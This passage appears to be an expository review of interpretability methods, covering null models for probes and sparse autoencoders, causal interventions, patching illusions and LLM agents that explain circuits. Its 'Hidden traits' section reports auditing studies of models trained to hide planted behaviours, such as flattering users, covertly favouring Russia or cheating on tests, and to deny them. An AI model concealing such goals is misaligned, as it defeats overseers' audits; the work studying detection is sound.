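### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

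Méloux and colleagues named their paper after a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. They produced a similar result with BERT, the language model that Bolukbasi studied. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also classified the reviews better than chance.

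The correlations are easy to dismiss because, among many directions, about one in twenty will pass a significance test by luck, and a standard correction for the number of tests removes them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't due to luck. Even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and a probe can learn to use the difference.

The full test used 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT's lead over the random networks was larger in the later layers, so it may still have learned something about sentiment. But beating random guessing, the usual comparison, was almost no evidence that it had.

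Two other probes fared better. For parts of speech, the middle layers beat the random networks, though by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline. For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used a small model called Pythia and randomized everything except its embeddings, the learned vectors that represent words at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead. Any claim that the model builds a map of the world would therefore have to be weaker, since much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

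The choice of null determines which question the test answers. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers add. Researchers can also reset a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained copy of the network. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which null they used. Several of these nulls take no more compute than running the network once, so compute is a poor reason to omit them, even with large models.

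### High scores for random transformers

Sparse autoencoders need an automatic check more than probes do, because a single autoencoder can have tens of thousands of dictionary items and nobody can read the examples for all of them. Researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate an item and write a short description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the item is active in new passages. The *auto-interpretability score* measures how often these predictions are right.

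Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. (A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models.) They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. For each SAE they sampled 100 items. The scoring model saw passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

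In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The scoring itself worked, because a control that replaced each word's input vector with new noise every time the word appeared scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that auto-interpretability scores did separate the two in single-layer transformers. A researcher who had checked the metric only on small models might have trusted it on large ones.

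Heap and colleagues suspected that the items differed in kind, so they measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. If pᵢ is the share of an item's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An item that is active only on "because" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it mostly stayed low, because their items tended to stand for one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word *because*" is easy to write and to score. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a rough stand-in for abstractness, but it revealed a difference between the trained and random models that the standard score did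 not.

### What a random network keeps

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the items found in random transformers are real. Suppose that an input vector x is a combination of a few features, so that x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each feature is present (mostly zeros) and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are present in the same amounts but in new directions, so an SAE can find them as well as it could before. Real networks also apply functions such as max(0, ·), for which this result doesn't hold exactly, but in Heap's small experiments random two-layer networks still gave outputs that SAEs could describe sparsely. This happened even when the inputs were pure noise, which suggests that a random network may also create some of the structure.

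The reply is correct, and it means that if a random network scores as well as a trained one, the score is evidence about the text and the architecture. Saying that a network has *learned* a feature is a claim about how the trained network differs from the random one, which an average auto-interpretability score doesn't measure.

### SAEs with parts that cannot learn

Heap's team randomized the network and let the SAE learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which items are active for a given input, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each item adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were fixed at random values. In another, they could turn by at most about 37 degrees from their random starting points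 (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In the third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, and the SAE could learn only the decoder and the thresholds for activity.

The best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. On auto-interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5, they scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90. On sparse probing, which uses the one item that best tracks a concept such as sentiment as a classifier, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This last test changes an item's values to try to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

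The headline numbers come from different baselines, however, as the scores of Korznikov and colleagues for one common SAE design in the middle of the model Gemma-2-2B make clear:

| Version of the SAE | Variation in activations it reconstructs | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions, fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random directions, able to turn up to 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
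| Random encoder, fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every metric. Across two SAE designs and three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on reconstruction. Some of the ties are also weak evidence that the baselines are as good as trained SAEs. The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of the edits worked there, so the test could not have separated good SAEs from bad ones.

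The baselines had also learned more than the word "random" suggests. An auto-interpretability score depends only on when an item is active, which the encoder controls, and two of the three baselines had an encoder that was free to learn. The third had a random encoder, which makes it the purest null for interpretability, and only about 30 per cent of its items scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction that can turn by at most 37 degrees has practically no chance of reaching any given feature exactly. But a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. When they tightened the limit so that the best possible similarity was about 0.3, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial alignment probably explains little of the result.

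Even with these reservations, the two studies undermine most of what people had inferred from the scores. A high auto-interpretability score shows that a description predicts when an item is active, but not that the network learned the feature in training or that the SAE divides the activations the way the network does. Sparse probing has the further weakness that it picks the best of 73,728 items for each concept, and among that many, some will track the concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each measure separately. They think a design that clearly outperformed the baselines would offer stronger evidence that it had learned real features.

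### Scores that do tell the difference

Some measures pass this kind of check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) worked with image models and photographs that people had already labelled, for instance with the colour and pattern of each part of a bird. They used a matching score to find the item, or small group of items, that is active on the photographs with a given label and inactive on the rest. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the "spotted" items switched on and the "plain" items switched off.

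One study compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The score based on edited photographs dropped to nearly zero in both controls, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Three older measures were less reliable. One hardly changed, another failed on the bird photographs but not on everyday scenes, and the third gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

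The edited photographs are a much more severe test than a description written after the fact, because an item that tracked woodland backgrounds instead of spots would not respond to the edit. The two scores also diverged for one SAE design on the bird photographs, where larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. But the method can only find concepts that somebody has labelled, so it would miss a feature that people have no word for. Its untrained SAE was random throughout, which makes it an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov's partly trained ones.

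Random-weight controls can also support a method used on language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way of finding features in single dimensions of a transformer's activations. Its discovery score was between 0.76 and 0.84 on three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 on random versions of them. In 600 tries on the random models, a label-free search for features found one candidate, which responded to an incoherent set of words that included "widely" and "itched". The control used only one random version of each model. By the formula above, one random network can never give a p-value below 0.5, so the evidence for the method depends on the size of the gap between the trained and random scores.

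Méloux and colleagues still call passing such a check "a low bar". Suppose that neuron 379 responded to arcs better than any neuron in a hundred random copies of InceptionV1. That would rule out the architecture as the source of its behaviour. But a neuron that had learned to detect clocks might also beat every random copy, so the test would not show whether neuron 379 detects arcs or clocks. Beating a null model rules out the hypothesis that there is nothing to find, but not any rival explanation that also depends on training.

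### Data and circuits with a known answer

A known answer lets researchers check whether a method got the right result. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs this way, using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, treated them as the true features, and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They also gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, which researchers normally have to guess.

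When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about two thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features; one recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. All four designs then reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. They had found mostly the common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8 per cent of features account for roughly 55 per cent of the activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the variation while missing nearly all the features.

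The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones. The ranking was similar on a separate benchmark with related features, with TopK ahead. But TopK had no advantage on real activations, where its partly frozen versions again came close to the fully trained version. Success on artificial data may therefore be a poor guide to success on a real model. Failure on artificial data is more worrying, because the researchers had made the task easier than the real one.

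Testing methods that find circuits requires networks whose circuits are already known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of each part is known. But compiled weights look very little like trained weights, and a method might do well on one kind and badly on the other. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 86 transformers, each trained to carry out a known circuit. The training rewarded a network when replacing a part's activations with those from another input had the same effect as making the matching replacement in the program, and penalised it when parts outside the circuit affected the output.

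These tests can show what kinds of mistakes a method makes, which experiments on ordinary networks cannot. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran three circuit-finding methods on 16 of these transformers. Between 72 and 81 per cent of their errors were real connections they missed, and the rest were false connections they included. A researcher using one of these methods therefore has more reason to worry about missing connections than false ones, at least if the benchmark resembles the network in question.

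Researchers can also use networks with a known answer to test faithfulness, the measure they usually rely on when the answer is unknown. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the whole network's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) collected 1,680 circuits from four methods on 14 tasks and compared them with reference circuits. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, the one that matched the reference less well sometimes had the higher faithfulness. However, on one task the reference circuit itself scored only 34 per cent for faithfulness, and several automatically found circuits scored higher. A reference circuit that people found by studying a trained model is a good hypothesis about that model, whereas a compiled circuit is known by construction.

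### Hidden traits

Larger language models are too complicated to compile by hand, so researchers instead plant a behaviour in them and ask auditors, who aren't told what it is, to find it. In one early auditing game, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Such games are hard to repeat, because people who already know the answer can't take part as auditors.

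Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Ten guesses is generous, but the agent got ten whichever tool it used, so the comparison between tools is fair.

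With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool used a second language model to write many opening texts for the target to continue, and raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

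There were exceptions. One model argued against AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features about regulation and government, though it succeeded in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. Another model was cheating on programming tests, and the SAE pointed to competitive programming, which was close. But the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. A planted trait therefore tests the tool and its user together, and either may cause a failure.

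When a tool finds a planted trait, how much that success means depends on how the trait was trained into the network. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless traits in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each trait with seven procedures, adjusted so that the models showed the trait about equally often. If a tool's success depended only on the strength of the behaviour, the trait should have been about equally easy to find in all seven versions.

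How often the tools found the trait depended on how it had been trained into the model. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the trait 41 per cent of the time on average. The rate was about 11 per cent when the researchers instead worked the trait into the model's original training on preferred answers, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise. It averaged 16 per cent for models that learned the trait from another model's answers. The ranking of the procedures also changed with the trait and the tool. Retraining one family of models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance differences in training do not explain the spread.

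Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways. Their best results generally required a copy of the model from before the trait was planted, which the auditor of a real system may not have. Planted traits seem easier to find the more artificially they are planted, so a tool that finds them may still miss a trait that arose by accident. If a tool fails even on easy planted traits, an auditor has little reason to expect it to do better on others.

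## Evidence from intervening on a network

Researchers can check an explanation against a trait they planted in a network, but most claims are about networks with no planted trait. To find out whether such a network uses a particular part, researchers change that part and see what happens to the output. How much they learn depends on how they define a cause and on what else the change affects.

### Causes and parts

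The philosopher James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Barometers fall before storms, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down, so the reading does not cause the storm. An intervention in Woodward's sense may affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. Lowering the air pressure over a whole county would lower the reading and might well bring on a storm, but that would not show that the reading caused the storm. Woodward also accepts causal relations that hold only within limits, as when more weight stretches a spring further until the spring gives way.

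Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed using experiments in both directions to tell which of the things that affect a behaviour are parts of its mechanism. Changing a part should change the behaviour, and starting the behaviour should change the part's activity. Stopping a person's heart stops them from solving a crossword, but starting a crossword hardly affects the heart, so by this test the heart is not part of the mechanism for solving crosswords. Sweaty palms aren't part of it either, because a hard clue may make a person's palms sweat, but drying them doesn't make the clue easier.

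The experiment with drawn arcs changed the network's input and measured the response of neuron 379, but it did not test how changing the neuron affects the network's performance. Ablating the neuron would test this. If ablation changed nothing, and no other neuron had taken over, the neuron's response would be like sweaty palms, which can accompany a task without helping a person perform it. If ablation hurt the network equally on every kind of picture, the neuron would be more like the heart, which a person needs for every task.

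### What each kind of evidence allows

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers committed themselves to causal claims of this kind when they began to speak of mechanisms and circuits, and that they should match these words to their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. The lowest, association, concerns whether two things go together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one thing changes the other. The highest, the counterfactual, concerns whether the outcome of one particular case would have been different under other conditions. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

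Their running example is refusal, where a language model turns down a harmful request. On the rung of association, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and check whether the activations in some layer predict this:

p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

Here h stands for the activations. If the two sides differ, researchers can claim only that refusal is decodable from that layer, not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. Suppose an earlier layer detects that a prompt mentions weapons and passes this information both to the layer under study and, by another route, to whatever produces the refusal. The activations in the layer under study would then predict refusal without contributing to it. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by Yanai Elazar and others, which found that how easily a probe could extract a property did not correlate with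 how much the model's performance depended on it.

To intervene on a network, researchers overwrite the activations with a chosen value h̃, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare p(refusal | do(h = h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. The *do* marks a value set by the experimenter rather than computed by the network. A difference shows that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals. For example, Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusal that researchers had identified in chat-formatted text and that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

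A counterfactual claim is about a single run. For example, researchers might take a jailbreak that worked and ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that prompt. Joshi and colleagues add that such a claim requires a model of how the parts depend on one another and what stays fixed, and that patching does not supply one. They therefore think most "counterfactual" claims in the field are really claims about interventions.

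Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it the same, whereas a patient either took the drug or did not. This is a good reason to think that interventions can answer counterfactual questions about activations, and Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching gives the counterfactual answer. Rerunning the network does not help with a claim such as "if the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused", because someone would first have to decide which activations would then have been different.

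Joshi and colleagues also warn against calling a set of parts "the mechanism" when patching has shown only that changing them is enough to shift the output. Researchers can copy activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not, to see if this restores the answer, or copy them the other way, to see if this destroys it. If either of two parts can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one does nothing. If the network needs both, restoring one does nothing, but disrupting one destroys the answer. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements, which is a reason to follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both.

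### Neurons that prefer one class

Research on single neurons began on the rung of association. Researchers found neurons that responded to cat faces, or to positive sentiment in text, and offered them as an explanation of what the network was doing. A common measure of this preference in image classifiers is the class selectivity index,

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class of picture and b its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

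Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether selective units matter more, setting each unit to zero in turn and measuring how much worse the network did. They chose zero because replacing a unit's activation with its average value did more damage. In a small network that read handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. A much larger network trained on ImageNet also showed no sign that selective units were more important.

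Other ablation studies complicated this. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but found that it badly damages accuracy on some classes, not always the ones the unit responded to most strongly. Gains on other classes often made up for the losses. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that matter for most classes, some that matter for a few and some that don't matter. In language models, one team found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating others, while another team ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" and got an unclear result.

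Redundancy probably accounts for part of the disagreement. But even a perfect ablation shows only what a trained network relies on, not whether it could have learned to work without it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on selectivity.

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss to

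ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

When α is zero, training is normal. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. Penalising selectivity should raise accuracy if selectivity harms the network, lower accuracy if the network needs it, and leave accuracy unchanged if selectivity is a by-product.

They trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Even with selectivity down to 0.12, the networks were as accurate as ordinary ones, and only stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In a different network and dataset, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2 per cent of accuracy. They had expected that rewarding selectivity would help or make no difference, but even the mildest reward hurt accuracy,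 and a strong one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

The penalty might have spread selectivity across combinations of neurons, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity they could find. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. So the training had mostly removed selectivity rather than spreading it across neurons.

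This is good evidence that an image classifier can do without much class selectivity. However, the penalty may not be a clean intervention by Woodward's standard, since it could change other things about the network that affect accuracy, and those changes might explain the gain of two percentage points. Leavitt and Morcos warn that they studied only image classifiers. They also studied selectivity only for whole classes, so a network might need curve detectors even if it does not need cat detectors.

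### Putting circuits to the test

Claims about circuits are more ambitious than claims about neurons, since they say which parts carry out a behaviour together. The circuit hypothesis is that a language model does each of its tasks mainly through a small subnetwork. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, worked out what an ideal circuit would have to be like and turned each requirement into a statistical test:

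- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On a random example, the circuit alone and the whole model should be equally likely to do better. Shi and colleagues allowed each to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence** tests localization, meaning that the circuit contains everything the task needs. Without the circuit, the rest of the model should do well or badly on an example regardless of how the whole model does on it.
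- **Minimality** tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. To judge how small an effect counts as none, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, removed connections from those paths and used the resulting changes as a yardstick.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two were compiled Tracr circuits with a known structure, and researchers had found the other four by studying trained models.

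| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Reverse a sequence; compute the share of x's in it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Complete a repeated name, such as the second "Dursley" in a sentence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Give the next variable name in a description of Python code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
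| Greater-than | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits, which did worst, come from GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text and the most realistic of the models. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

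Passing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to show a departure from the ideal. With too few examples, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure, so the tests' severity, in Mayo's sense, is unknown. The success of the compiled circuits shows that good circuits can pass, but not how often flawed ones would. Shi and colleagues also found that the circuits' performance was sensitive to the experimental set-up.

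The damage from a knockout can depend on what replaces the missing activations. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a similar sentence, such as the war sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, knocking out either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit by.

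### Interventions that mislead

Redundancy can hide the effect of an ablation in transformers too. Some of their attention heads, the units that move information from one word to another, are backup heads that do little until another head is ablated.

Patching can mislead in the opposite direction, by giving an effect through a route that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes one number, x, and has three hidden neurons:

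h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the network computes it through h₃ alone. Nothing takes h₁ as input. The output takes h₂ as input, but h₂ is always zero, so that path is dormant.

Suppose researchers think that the network stores x in a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. They run it on 3, which gives the activations (3, 0, 3), and then patch in the value of that direction from a run on 7, which has the activations (7, 0, 7). The patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 3 to 7 by adding 2 to each neuron, so the activations become (5, 2, 3) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. Patching h₃, the neuron that normally carries x to the output, would have given the same result, so the experiment seems to confirm the researchers' hypothesis even though it is false.

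The illusion arises because the direction is half h₁, which carries the information but cannot affect the output, and half h₂, which can affect the output but is zero in both runs. Makelov and his co-authors suggest removing the half that cannot affect the output and patching again. Here that leaves only h₂, so the effect disappears, which shows that the original result was an illusion. If the effect had survived, that would have been evidence against an illusion. They also suggest comparing how much the two halves vary across ordinary inputs, since a dormant route hardly varies.

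Checking whether a patch pushes the activations unnaturally far would not have helped, because the patch moved them about 2.8 and the two ordinary runs are about 5.7 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes more generally that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the scale of natural activations.

The same thing seems to happen in real language models. On the indirect-object task, Makelov's team patched one direction in a layer and reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8 per cent. It is suspicious when a direction has a much larger effect than the layer containing it, but this isn't proof, because the direction that the team judged to be genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location.

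Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that effects through dormant routes can still be meaningful. Such effects can support a claim about how to control a model, since any route that works will do, but they give little evidence about how the model produces its ordinary behaviour if it never produces them by itself. The same distinction applies to steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to make a model more polite or more likely to refuse. Joshi and colleagues say that successful steering identifies a way to control the behaviour, but leaves open whether the model itself uses that direction to represent politeness or refusal.

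Lee and colleagues describe two further problems with interventions on features. Many interventions change several behaviours at once, so their effects do not show what the feature is for, and the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. In either case, a researcher cannot say in advance what result would refute a claim about the feature. Even when an intervention changes only one behaviour, and does so consistently, the result may be compatible with more than one circuit.

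### Agents that test hypotheses about circuits

Checking many parts against all these possibilities takes a lot of work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tried giving this work to agents based on language models. They used 84 small transformers from InterpBench and labelled the role of each of the 163 parts in the models' circuits. They left out the indirect-object task because an agent might remember published work on it.

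Their system, HyVE, receives a circuit and studies one part at a time. It records how the part behaves, proposes a role for it, and writes a plan for an intervention that specifies which result would support the proposal and which would refute it. Then it runs the experiment. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, taking the failed one into account. After three failures, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. In the table, the label score is the share of parts that HyVE correctly assigned to one of five types of role, and the description score rates its written description of each part.

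| Language model | Labels | Descriptions | Task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Of the 163 parts, 72 had the same label, so an agent that always chose it would have scored 0.44 on the labels. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best score on them was below 0.6. The scoring was deliberately strict, however, because two language models graded each description and the lower grade counted.

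The models were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. When people checked a sample of 17 parts, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always fitted the observations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran, but its experiment plans often tested the hypothesis only indirectly or partially. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed.

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the testing step. Its success at identifying the task fell from 0.83 to 0.69 with Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 with Claude, but by only 0.03 and 0.01 with the other two models. Testing therefore helped most where the agent could carry it out well.

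They then compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent that used the same Claude model but had no prescribed method. On 31 circuits, the two identified the task equally often, about 77 per cent of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the network, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network. Someone who read only its final answers could not have told which ones it had tested.

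The last experiment used a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. Some of the circuit's ten parts were backups, and others looked important on inspection but had little effect when changed. Claude described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini, which had the highest description and task scores on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong because it often mistook a signal correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, and newer models may do better. But Gemini's result suggests that good performance on small built-in circuits may not carry over to a normally trained model.

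### How often claims outrun the evidence

People also make Gemini's mistake, or at least write as if they do. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the inside of models and placed each claim on the ladder twice, once for its method and once for its wording. They classed probing as association, and ablation and patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "correlates with" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

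Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded on a higher rung than the method used. The gap was one rung in 76 cases, typically when a paper described the result of patching as "the circuit". It was two rungs in the other 23, for instance when a paper said a probe had shown what a model "encodes". The rate was highest in papers on finding circuits and lowest in papers on practical applications. It was 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space does not seem to be the reason.

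Joshi and colleagues warn that their audit measures how a reader could misunderstand a claim, whatever its author meant, and that the rate is not a rate of false findings. They took the words at face value, but an author who writes "the circuit" may only mean the circuit that the paper is about, and many researchers use "encodes" loosely for "is decodable from". In 12 of the 99 cases the gap rested entirely on conventions like these, and without them the rate falls to 47.0 per cent. The grading also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". On this scale, one of the papers they used to calibrate the grading made claims that went beyond its methods, although several groups had replicated its results.

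The figure is also uncertain because it depends on the grader. A language model did the original grading under human supervision. When seven models, including the original one, graded the same claims from fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Their agreement about the wording fell below the level the researchers had set in advance. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently. Its instructions for graders put the verb on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. The audit is therefore better evidence that such verbs have no settled meaning in the field than that half of the field's claims are exaggerated.

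In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu asked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. They list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every route by which the network produces the behaviour, the patch does not activate a normally inactive route, and the measured quantity captures the behaviour in question. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

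None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't discuss them. Five papers offered a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim. Both were written mainly to criticise existing methods, and one was by Makelov's team.

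Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and had one person code them, and they say the result does not estimate how common the problem is. They also had to decide when causal language amounts to a causal claim, since a paper that mentions "causal interventions" may use the phrase only to name its method. A looser rule would have changed the coding of three papers. An extension to 30 papers again found no such section, but this adds little evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and would have missed a section in the main text. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

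Papers may omit this section out of custom as well as a lack of rigour, and Lin and Liu concede that requiring it could produce boilerplate. They therefore ask authors to test or stress at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For the indirect-object circuit, an author could use the check that Makelov's team proposed, removing the part of the direction that has no downstream effect and then patching again.

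## When several explanations fit the same network

An experiment can meet every assumption that Lin and Liu list and still be consistent with several explanations. An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out all its rivals. The term comes from statistics, where it describes quantities that data can determine. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Measuring the sum more carefully would not tell us which, but measuring the difference as well would.

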